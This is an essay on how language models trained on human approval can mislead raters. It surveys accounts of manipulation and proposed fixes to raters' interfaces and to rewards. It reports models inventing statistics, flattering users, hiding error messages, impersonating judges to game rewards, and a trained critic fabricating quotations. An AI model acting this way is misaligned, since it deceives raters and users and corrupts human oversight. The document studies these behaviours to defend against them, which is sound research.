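The invented statistics plausibly have four of these, lacking only a clear intention and a proven vulnerability. An honest mistake has perhaps two, since the rater can't see the error and doesn't want a false belief. This ordering seems right, and it explains why the cases in between are hard to classify. But the view doesn't specify how much each feature counts or how many are enough, so two developers could agree on which features an answer has and still disagree about whether to remove it.

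In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) also point out a moral drawback, which is that there can't be one moral reason against all cases of manipulation if they share no common element. Jongepier and Klenk don't regard this as purely bad, because it may help explain why some manipulation is harmless.

One recent experiment bears on whether manipulation by models is a single thing. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ranked six leading models by how much they manipulated in each of several tasks, such as bargaining, debating and selling a product. Across five of the tasks, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With six models, a single correlation could easily be off by 0.45 by chance, but an average this low over ten pairs of tasks makes a strong general tendency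 to manipulate unlikely. However, the tasks measured different behaviour, from overstating how much one values something to contributing too little to a common pool, so the low correlations may show only that the researchers grouped unlike things under one name. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model that passes one test of manipulation will pass another.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Anne Barnhill (2022) thinks that applied ethics can often do without an agreed definition of manipulation. It is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, and then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. A strict definition can exclude cases that deserve attention. For example, none of the five accounts classifies the tangled program as manipulation, so a developer who relied on them would leave it alone, although nobody wants code that reviewers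 can't follow.

The best advice for people who build and test models seems to be to name the specific feature, because "the model invents sources" is easier to check and fix than "the model manipulates". But naming a feature doesn't show that it is objectionable. Raters like both clear writing and an assured tone. We need something like the bypassing account's concern with how well the rater can reason to explain why a developer should keep the clear writing and be suspicious of the assured tone.

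### Who is wronged?

Smith got into the psychiatric clinic by deceiving the police, and the clinic had to take him in. Raters are in a similar position to the police, because they are misled but others bear the consequences. A rater who approves a wrong program goes on to the next one, while the developer trusts a corrupted rating and users may end up running similar faulty programs.

Barnhill's 2014 definition of manipulation has trouble with this. It resembles the trickery account, but adds that the target must fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically, or in the present context probably, not in the target's self-interest. A wrong verdict cost Wen and colleagues' readers $1.50, but usually costs an ordinary paid rater nothing. If the present context is what counts, using the same invented statistics could count as manipulating a reader in the study but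 not a commercial rater.

Barnhill can appeal to the word "typically" in the definition, because being misled by false evidence is usually bad for people even if it doesn't harm this rater. This defense works only if the comparison is with people in general rather than with other paid raters, and the definition leaves that unclear. The definition applies much more easily to users who rate answers to their own questions, since they may act on the answers they approve.

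In Massimo Renzo's view, manipulators use the target's own ability to reason for their ends, which wrongs the target even if it doesn't harm them. But a model may have no ends of its own, and a paid rater has already agreed to use their judgment for someone else's ends. The rater still hasn't agreed to have that judgment spoiled, so they have a complaint, though a small one.

Sophie Gibert (2023) denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) quotes her view that it wrongs people only when it infringes some other right of theirs against interference. Her examples include a saleswoman who shows a customer the expensive suits first, so that the ties seem cheap, and a basketball player who taunts an opponent into taking risky shots. Both tactics make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither is wrong.

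Applying this to RLHF shifts attention from the definition of manipulation to what each person is owed. Raters may have a right not to be misled, though a rater whose job is to catch errors has accepted some risk of it, much as the basketball player accepts taunts. Users have accepted much less risk. They are harmed by the rater's mistake and are also targets themselves, because the same persuasive style reaches them directly. Developers have the weakest complaint, since they chose the reward. They are also the most likely to have duties to anyone, as it is doubtful that a language model has any.

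Parmer replies that Gibert has no general theory of these rights. She explains why it is wrong to mislead someone with a carefully chosen truth by appealing to a right not to be misled. Parmer considers this right ad hoc and hard to distinguish from the right against manipulation that she rejects. His objection to her explanation of what makes manipulation wrong is fair, but it weakens the practical point less, because users have a claim not to be misled whether or not anyone manipulated the raters first.

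### The definitions developers use

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass their rational agency. This rule combines the exploitation and bypassing accounts, and it covers raters because it applies to people in general. The constitution also treats covertness as a warning sign: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

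The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* committed the company to not letting its models "be used for" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This mainly concerns what people do with a model and has little to do with raters. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that two of the values are honesty about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and support for people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar.

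Together, the two values cover much of what counts as manipulation, though they don't define it. Honesty about what the model does and knows would rule out hiding error messages and inventing statistics. Supporting people's understanding is close to the opposite of bypassing their reasoning, which the bypassing account condemns. Neither value requires proof that the model meant to mislead, and both apply to raters as much as to other people.

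A written rule of either kind has an obvious limit, though, if the developer relies on the same easily misled raters to enforce it.

Google DeepMind has gone furthest in turning a definition of manipulation into a measurement. Its paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". A model can do this by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information, and the result is what Noggle calls a faulty mental state. The definition therefore combines bypassing, exploitation and trickery, and the word "deliberately" makes intention a requirement. Zaman and colleagues use a similar definition without requiring intention, treating manipulation purely as a property of the model's output.

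The DeepMind researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and had most of them discuss a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining participants read cards that favoured one side.

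An AI judge then searched the public policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. But how often the model used these tactics was a poor guide to how much influence it had. On that topic, the two versions changed people's minds about equally often, and both did so more often than the cards. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to come round to the model's side, though these are only correlations, and the model may have turned to such appeals when someone was already resisting.

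The participants weren't raters, and their judgments didn't train the model. The definition could still cover a rater, at least where the model acts deliberately. The search for the eight tactics would mostly miss the ways a model misleads a rater, because a model can invent statistics, quote selectively, agree with the user or leave out an error message without using any of them. The researchers also hold, citing Barnhill, that the outcome is harmful only if the change of mind goes against the target's own interest. They didn't test for that, but measured as a proxy how often people's beliefs and behaviour changed, compared with people who read the cards. This measure would count a paid rater whom a model persuaded to accept a wrong program, but the outcome wouldn't be harmful by the researchers' definition if the mistake didn't go against the rater's own interest.

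## How should the rater's interface change?

A rater's interface determines how much evidence they see, how long they have and which verdicts they can give. Lambert calls its design more of an art than a science, because the effects of small changes are not well studied. But researchers have tested some larger changes, and each account of manipulation supports different ones. The bypassing account supports giving raters better material to reason with, the covertness account supports telling them what is influencing them, and the exploitation account supports removing whatever their biases respond to. On the indifference account, the fault lies in the reward, so an interface can only help to detect it.

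Most of these changes would reduce mistaken approvals of every kind. A screen that helps raters spot an invented statistic will also help them spot an honest mistake, which developers want to catch anyway.

### Evidence and time

Since the bypassing account compares an answer with a faithful report, the obvious remedy is to show the rater what such a report would contain. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of something close to this at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker had researched each sentence on the web. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and a tenth group saw none of it.

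On the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. The only help that made a clear difference was showing raters the search results and selected quotations without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, which raised their accuracy to 73.3%. Where the fact-checker was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and where it was wrong, accuracy hardly changed. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% where the fact-checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones where it was wrong. Raters could reason from the quotations themselves, but they seem to have deferred to the verdict when they saw it.

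More time should also help, since the raters in Wen and colleagues' study had far too little to read the whole story. But increasing the time per answer from three minutes to eighteen, enough to read the story first, would cut a rater's output from twenty verdicts an hour to about three.

Keeping the short session but hiring more raters and taking a majority vote only helps if most raters tend to be right. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters with evidence were right about 75% of the time on the hardest sentences, and the majority was right about 85% of the time. But suppose a wrong answer fools each rater 65% of the time, which is close to the false positive rate on the reading task after training. If the raters judge independently, the majority of a panel of three will approve it 72% of the time, and a bigger panel working in the same short session will approve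 it even more often.

### Dividing the task

An interface can also support a rater's reasoning by breaking a long answer into pieces they can check. *DxHF* (2025) presents an interface that splits two competing answers into separate claims, colours the important ones and links claims on the same topic. Each of 160 crowdworkers compared five pairs of answers with it and five with a plain interface. Their choices matched the reference labels 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the plain one, and took 18 seconds longer on average with the new one. But the crowdworkers were choosing the more helpful answer, so the result doesn't show that they caught more errors. One participant warned that a rater could analyse the claims without reading the text as a whole. That rater might miss the fallacy about hybrid journals, which lies in how two claims fit together.

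In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem. They collected judgments from 416 raters on almost 4,000 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one version, an AI model divided each question into subtasks, suggested answers where it was confident, and left the rest to the rater. In another, a different model offered three possible answers with short rationales.

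| | Unaided | With subtasks | With three possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where the subtask model was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% | – |
| Accuracy where the other model was wrong | 36.7% | – | 20.6% |

These are majority verdicts from three raters. Overall accuracy barely moved, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, and correcting those errors is the main reason to have raters. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons don't establish cause and effect. One plausible explanation is that dividing a task does little for raters' reasoning when the AI does the parts. On one set of questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

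### Critiques and debates

A critic can point out what an answer leaves out. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues presented CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

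In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model can strengthen its case by exposing what the other leaves out, so debate is a natural way to counter cherry-picked quotations. Khan and colleagues' 2024 study, which supplied data for one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, found that debates helped judges who couldn't see a story the debaters had read. Other early results were less positive, especially when the debates were short or the debaters knew no more than the judge.

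Two newer studies compared debate to a setup in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that might be wrong. The single-adviser setup is a reasonable proxy for ordinary RLHF, where the rater hears only the model's side.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. The adviser did the most damage when it argued against judgments that were already correct, only 49.3% of which were still correct by the end of the session.

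Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar scientific topics and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser. The debate group improved more, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, too few to separate the two final scores clearly. The COVID-19 study is better evidence that debate beats a single adviser.

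Debate did worse in the fact-checking study, where Jain and colleagues showed some raters two complete arguments, one for each verdict. These raters were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the evidence. This may be because neither side could reply to the other and point to a sentence the other's argument had left out.

### Warnings and labels

The covertness account supports disclosure, but some disclosures tell people nothing new. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbots to tell users they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults, each of whom discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot. Attitudes moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone already knew they were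 talking to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar null result for written messages. Raters also know that a model wrote the answer, so a label probably wouldn't help them.

A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's goal and instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, and their attitudes moved only 6.3 points. Even a general warning can reduce persuasion by a similar amount. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut attitude change by about 48%. Whether the warning also revealed which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference.

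Both studies measured political attitudes, so they don't show whether the people who resisted were better informed. Raters need to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just become harder to convince. Suppose half of all answers are right, and raters approve 70% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. If a warning makes them approve a fifth fewer of each, the rates fall to 56% and 52%. The false positive rate drops by 13 points, but an approved answer is still right only about 52% of the time.

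Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the fact-checker's output could mislead them, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. They might have relied on it even more without the warnings. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which persistent disclaimers tended to improve how people relied on a model.

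### Marking tactics as they appear

A more ambitious form of disclosure marks each persuasive tactic in the text. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that does this during a conversation. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half of them used the DISARM interface, which works as follows:

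1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that it may be manipulative and names the type of pressure in that reply.
2. From then on, a tag marks every reply that applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure.
3. If the user clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it might work and which hidden goal it may serve.
4. A summary counts the tactics used over the whole conversation.

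People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. This is the largest protective effect in these disclosure studies.

But a developer could not just put DISARM on a rater's screen. The researchers had the chatbot choose its tactic before writing each reply, and took the tags from that plan. A model trained on approval doesn't label its tactics and may not plan them at all. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and a language model agreed with them barely more than chance would predict. This supports Klenk's point that the wording of a message often doesn't reveal whether it is manipulative.

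The results also don't show whether the tags would have discouraged people from taking good advice, because everyone in the study talked to a manipulative chatbot. DISARM looks for tactics such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, so it would have nothing to tag in a wrong program that passes the rater's tests.

Complete logs are a better remedy for the agent that hides its error messages. If the operating system keeps a record that the agent can't alter, redirecting the messages no longer hides the failure. Real logs can be very long, so the rater would also need a tool that finds the errors.

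### Working around the rater's biases

On the exploitation account, the developer should either change the rater's habits or remove what triggers them. Practice seems to help with habits. In Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time in an early round and 82.7% in a later one, when the same pool of people had more experience. In the later round, showing raters evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Developers therefore need to recheck whether an aid still helps as raters gain experience.

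But raters won't learn from practice that a cue has lost its value. If precise figures used to indicate a correct answer but now appear just as often in wrong ones, raters need to see recent mistakes with the gold label attached. The developer would have to repeat this training for each new version of the model.

Style blinding removes the trigger instead. Another program could rewrite every answer in the same plain prose, with a similar length and layout, before raters see it. An assured tone could then no longer win approval. Invented statistics would survive the rewriting, however, and the program might remove real warning signs by tidying up an argument that contradicts itself or deleting an honest "I'm not sure". Standardising layout and length seems safer than changing expressions of doubt.

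Matching raters to tasks can prevent some biases. If a user says they think the answer is B, the developer can ask someone who hasn't seen that opinion to rate the reply. The new rater may still make mistakes, but not because they enjoyed being agreed with.

Developers can also send people only the questions on which they are likely to do better than an AI judge. Jain and colleagues used their fact-checker's verdict where it was confident and the majority verdict of evidence-assisted raters elsewhere. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. The approach doesn't yet work on Shi and colleagues' wider range of questions. Perfectly matching each question to people or the AI would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but the rules they tested did slightly worse on average than relying on whichever of the two was better.

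A rater who has run out of time should also be able to say so. If the interface forces them to guess, a confident tone may sway the guess, and the reward model will then learn from it. In Carro and colleagues' study, people's verdicts after a debate were 61.3% accurate, rising to 74.0% when only those given with at least 75% confidence were kept. But confidence is a poor filter if training has made wrong answers convincing. Wen and colleagues' raters already had a five-point confidence scale, and they approved wrong answers with high confidence more often after the model was trained. Asking for confidence is probably more useful after the rater has heard the opposing argument.

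### Detecting what the reward favours

The interface's software can look for signs of the problem, although it can't change what training favours. The simplest check is to search the source for every quotation in an answer. Jain and colleagues could guarantee raters that the quotations they saw came word for word from a web page. A similar check would have flagged the invented research findings about open-access journals before any rater read them.

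The software would pass the cherry-picked quotation about the Belphins because the quotation is genuine. A tick beside it might even make the argument more convincing. To detect selective quotation, the software would also have to search for evidence for the other answer.

Other checks compare several answers. The developer could ask a question twice, once with the user leaning towards A and once towards B, and record whether the model changes its answer. The developer could also track how often quotations fail the search before and after training. If invented quotations become more common as approval rises, the reward is probably favouring them.

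Helping raters catch bad answers may not be enough to change what the model learns. In the reading task, a rater with a better interface could have rejected the invented evidence. But Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models had no access to the story, so they would have had no reliable way to learn why the evidence was rejected.

### One screen, four designs

Each account implies a different change to the three-minute reading screen. The last two columns of the table are predictions based on the cases, not experimental results.

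| Account | Changes to the screen | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | Eighteen minutes; passages for and against both options beside the argument | 1 (fabricated statistics), 2 (cherry-picked quotation), usually 3 (subtle fallacy) | 6 (agreement with the user), if the rater is that user and wants to be right |
| Covertness | A notice that training favoured answers people approve, and that the argument may invent or omit evidence | 1, if the rater then searches for the quotation | 2 and 3, because the rater still lacks time |
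| Exploitation | A standard layout, no sign of the user's opinion, a "can't tell" option, and training on recent mistakes | 6, sometimes 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Indifference | An automatic search for each quotation, and a second answer to the same question with the user's opinion reversed | 1 and 6 | 2 and 3 |

The interface needs equivalent changes for the cases that involve programs and agents. On the bypassing account, it should include harder tests, written by someone else, to deal with the wrong program that passes the rater's tests (case 4). It should also let the rater reject code they can't follow, such as the tangled program (case 5). A complete log would show the hidden error messages (case 7).

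The bypassing design would catch the most, including many honest mistakes (case 9). It should also do the least harm to a correct answer with genuine evidence (case 8), because the extra passages would support it. The covertness design could make raters wary of everything and so less likely to approve that answer.

I would combine passages for both options with the automatic search for quotations. The search is practical to run on every answer. Even the COVID-19 debates took about eleven minutes each, so a developer would probably have to save longer sessions for long or difficult answers.

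### When the assistant misleads the rater

In practice, another AI model will usually find the passages for both options. If this assistant also learned from people's approval, it may have learned to be convincing in the same way as the model under review. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

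The assistant that helps raters can even be the model they are rating. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a rating platform that shows raters reference notes retrieved for each question, which the bypassing account would support. But the platform also shows them an analysis of the user's intent written by the model in training, so that model can influence its raters through the analysis as well as through its answers.

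Changing the form of the assistance can reduce the danger. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose which legal provision to cite when reporting illegal content. When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct choice were about eleven times higher with "evaluative" assistance, which generally lays out evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional explanation. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about four to 28 times. Earlier work cited by Jain and colleagues suggests that asking raters for a verdict before they see any advice may also help.

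Expertise offers raters limited protection against a system's errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of a system that rates teaching videos, and experts caught only 44% of them. Developers should test any assistant they give to raters the same way, because average accuracy can hide the damage, as it did when raters worked through subtasks.

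## How should the reward change?

A better screen gives the developer more accurate ratings, but the language model learns only from the reward that the developer computes from them. Each account of manipulation implies a different fault in that reward. On the bypassing account, it encourages the model to change the rater's thinking in ways that don't help them judge. On the covertness account, it leaves out facts that the rater couldn't see. On the exploitation account, it includes the rater's biases. On the indifference account, it would favour the same wording whether or not the answer was right.

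### Ignoring changes in the rater

Some things are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call them "delicate", and give a person's political beliefs as an example. They diagram the paths by which a system's action affects its reward. If a path runs through something delicate, the system has an incentive to control that thing. A path-specific objective trains the system only on the effects that reach the reward by other paths. To compute this objective, the developer works out what the reward would have been if the delicate thing had developed as it would after some harmless default action.

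In the simplest example, an agent earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path but only 1 point by a long one, because the ice cream melts in the meantime. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective gets its reward as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

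A developer could treat a chatbot user's mood and opinions as delicate. Suppose a user mentions that they might leave their job, and the chatbot encourages their anger until they are sure they want to leave. Ordinary training would use the angry user's rating. A path-specific objective would use a prediction of how the user would have rated the advice in their original mood, so the chatbot would not get a higher reward for making them angry.

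The idea is harder to apply to a paid rater who judges a single answer. The answer can win approval only by changing what the rater believes, so excluding all approval won that way would leave nothing to reward. In keeping with the bypassing account, the developer could instead score the answer using the beliefs a rater would have formed from a faithful report of the model's evidence. Invented statistics would then add nothing to the score, because the report wouldn't contain them. But someone would have to write the report, and a developer who could produce one for every answer would have little need for the rater.

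Standard RLHF already includes a weak version of this remedy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that learning a model of people's preferences and then freezing it is a special case of their method. A reward model that stays fixed during a training run gives the language model no incentive to change raters' standards during that run. But it also preserves the raters' blind spots, which the language model can still exploit.

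Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but it didn't stop the drift, some of which occurred even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to change people makes a system safe only if the system is unlikely to harm them by accident, which the researchers concede is hard to prove. The test didn't involve a language model or human raters.

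The method might also satisfy someone who holds the trickery account. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, on its definition of intention, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal chain runs from its decision through that outcome to its goal. If a model has really learned an objective that its decisions can't affect by misleading the rater, it can mislead the rater only as a side effect.

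### Rewarding answers that are easy to check

The bypassing account also gives a reason to reward answers that a rater can check by reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train for this on school maths problems with known answers. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

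Their alternative trains two models in turn:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do.
3. The verifier starts afresh and trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions. The cycle then repeats.

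In the most successful version of the prover's reward, any solution that convinces the verifier less than average gets a fixed penalty. Above that average, a prover in the helpful role earns more for a more convincing correct solution and, unlike in RLHF, loses more for a more convincing wrong one.

After several rounds of training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, although the prover now solved substantially more problems. The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. This didn't significantly improve people's judgments, but the comparison was a pilot study with design flaws. In another flawed pilot, people found the sneaky solutions harder to catch as training went on. Those solutions are useful for training the verifier, but the method also produces a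 model that is good at misleading people who are short of time.

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model rewarded only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026) put the gap at about 60% to 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They avoid this gap by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this version may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test the translations on people.

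Readers can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the solver found the answer, so it doesn't matter much if the translator's version differs from the solver's reasoning. The difference would matter more for the question about the Belphins, where a translator might write a tidy defence of an answer the solver had guessed.

### Rating the outcome

If the rater can't see an error, the reward should depend on something that reveals it. Chandna and colleagues did this in their repaired reading task by giving both the reward model and the language model the whole story. But sometimes no document can settle the question when the rater gives a rating. For example, a shopper may not find out whether a television has the right resolution until it arrives.

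A rating at the end of a chat depends on what the user expects to happen next, and a chatbot can inflate those expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes delaying the rating. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the user makes a decision, a language model simulates the outcome, and the rating comes after that. The simulation can contain mistakes, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. The developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot then gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is.

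The researchers trained small models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the shopper and simulating the outcomes. They then recruited 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on hindsight ratings.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
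| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. At the end of the chat, people were about equally satisfied with the two assistants, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings couldn't have told which assistant was misleading people.

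However, these people judged finished models, and the ratings used in training came from simulated shoppers. The products also had a few well-defined features, so outcomes were easy to simulate. Liang and colleagues expect that longer, more complicated chains of consequences will need a more flexible simulation.

Hindsight should work well against the agent that hides its error messages, because a user who tries to run the software will soon discover that it isn't there. It helps less when a paid rater is deciding whether the Belphins are robots, because nothing that happens to the rater afterwards would reveal a mistake. It can also miss bad advice that leads people not to act. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have learned that an assistant had wrongly talked them out of a good product.

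### Subtracting the bias

On the exploitation account, the developer should find out how much a bias adds to the reward and take it away again. Shapira and colleagues work this out for agreement with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the response endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers derive the smallest penalty, λ, that stops training from making the model more agreeable, and prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible. In the earlier example, where raters prefer the endorsement in 60% of comparisons, λ is the gap between the scores for agreeing and correcting, about 0.41. Subtracting λ from the score for agreeing would keep the endorsement rate at 30% instead of letting strong training raise it to 76%. Making the model endorse false beliefs less often than it did at the start would require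 a larger penalty.

To apply the penalty, the developer has to know which users are wrong. If the developer can't tell and penalises all agreement by 0.41, a model that would have confirmed 95% of users' correct beliefs would, with the same strong training, confirm only about 71%. These figures are illustrative, but the problem is general, because subtracting a bias without knowing the right answer can also subtract deserved approval. Developers who overcorrected for length ran into the same problem.

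The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A response can endorse a belief by mentioning some things and not others, without saying "you're right", and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse beliefs this way. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several responses. Shapira and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their own smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of ordinary training.

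### Training against a critic

On the indifference account, the reward is flawed because it is the same for an invented study as for a real one. Adding an opponent that is rewarded for exposing the invention might change this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the raters.

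The team trained a model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as the judge and didn't change during training. Each debate went as follows:

1. The model wrote a solution.
2. The same model, now acting as a critic, wrote a short critique of it.
3. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times.
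4. The solver's reward was the share of decisions in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest.

The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results, except for one comparison model that they trained on those answers. They trained a second comparison model with a judge that saw only the solution.

Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is only two points, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the gain lasted, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

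The solver trained without a critic learned blatant tricks. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't show the same pattern.

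The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. But it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Some of its objections were fair, such as that the solver had skipped steps. Others were nitpicks, such as whether the numbers in a problem should be real or complex. The nitpicks persuaded the judge in some of its eight decisions, but rarely in a majority of them.

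Emphatic language was a bigger worry. The researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. At 150, the critic turned to bold text and forceful wording and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy held steady. In preliminary runs with no limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in those runs.

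The critic became less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its claims in capitals. The critic swayed the judge easily, but the researchers didn't vary the capitals separately from the false claims, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

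Letting the solver reply helped this weaker judge, bringing its accuracy close to what the standard judge had achieved with a single critique. But the solver's replies also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. Replies did not help the standard judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which tested debate without training, found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of that work, also reports no benefit from replies.

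Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of guilt, and point out that the developer keeps only the solver's first answer from the debate. A lying critic is easier to accept when the judge is an AI model, which the critic can game but not manipulate. If people judged the debates, the developer would be training a critic to talk raters out of correct verdicts to get a more honest solver.

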